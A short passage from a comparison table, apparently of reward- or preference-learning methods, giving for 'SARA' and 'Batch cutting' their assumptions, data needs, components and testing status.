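| SARA | Labels on fixed recordings are doubtful | 100 to 500 pairs in the tests | Two encoders and a store of recordings | Untested; offline only so far |
| Batch cutting | The user can set a limit on errors and has a good simulator | More as the limit rises | 16 reward networks and repeated planning | Untested |
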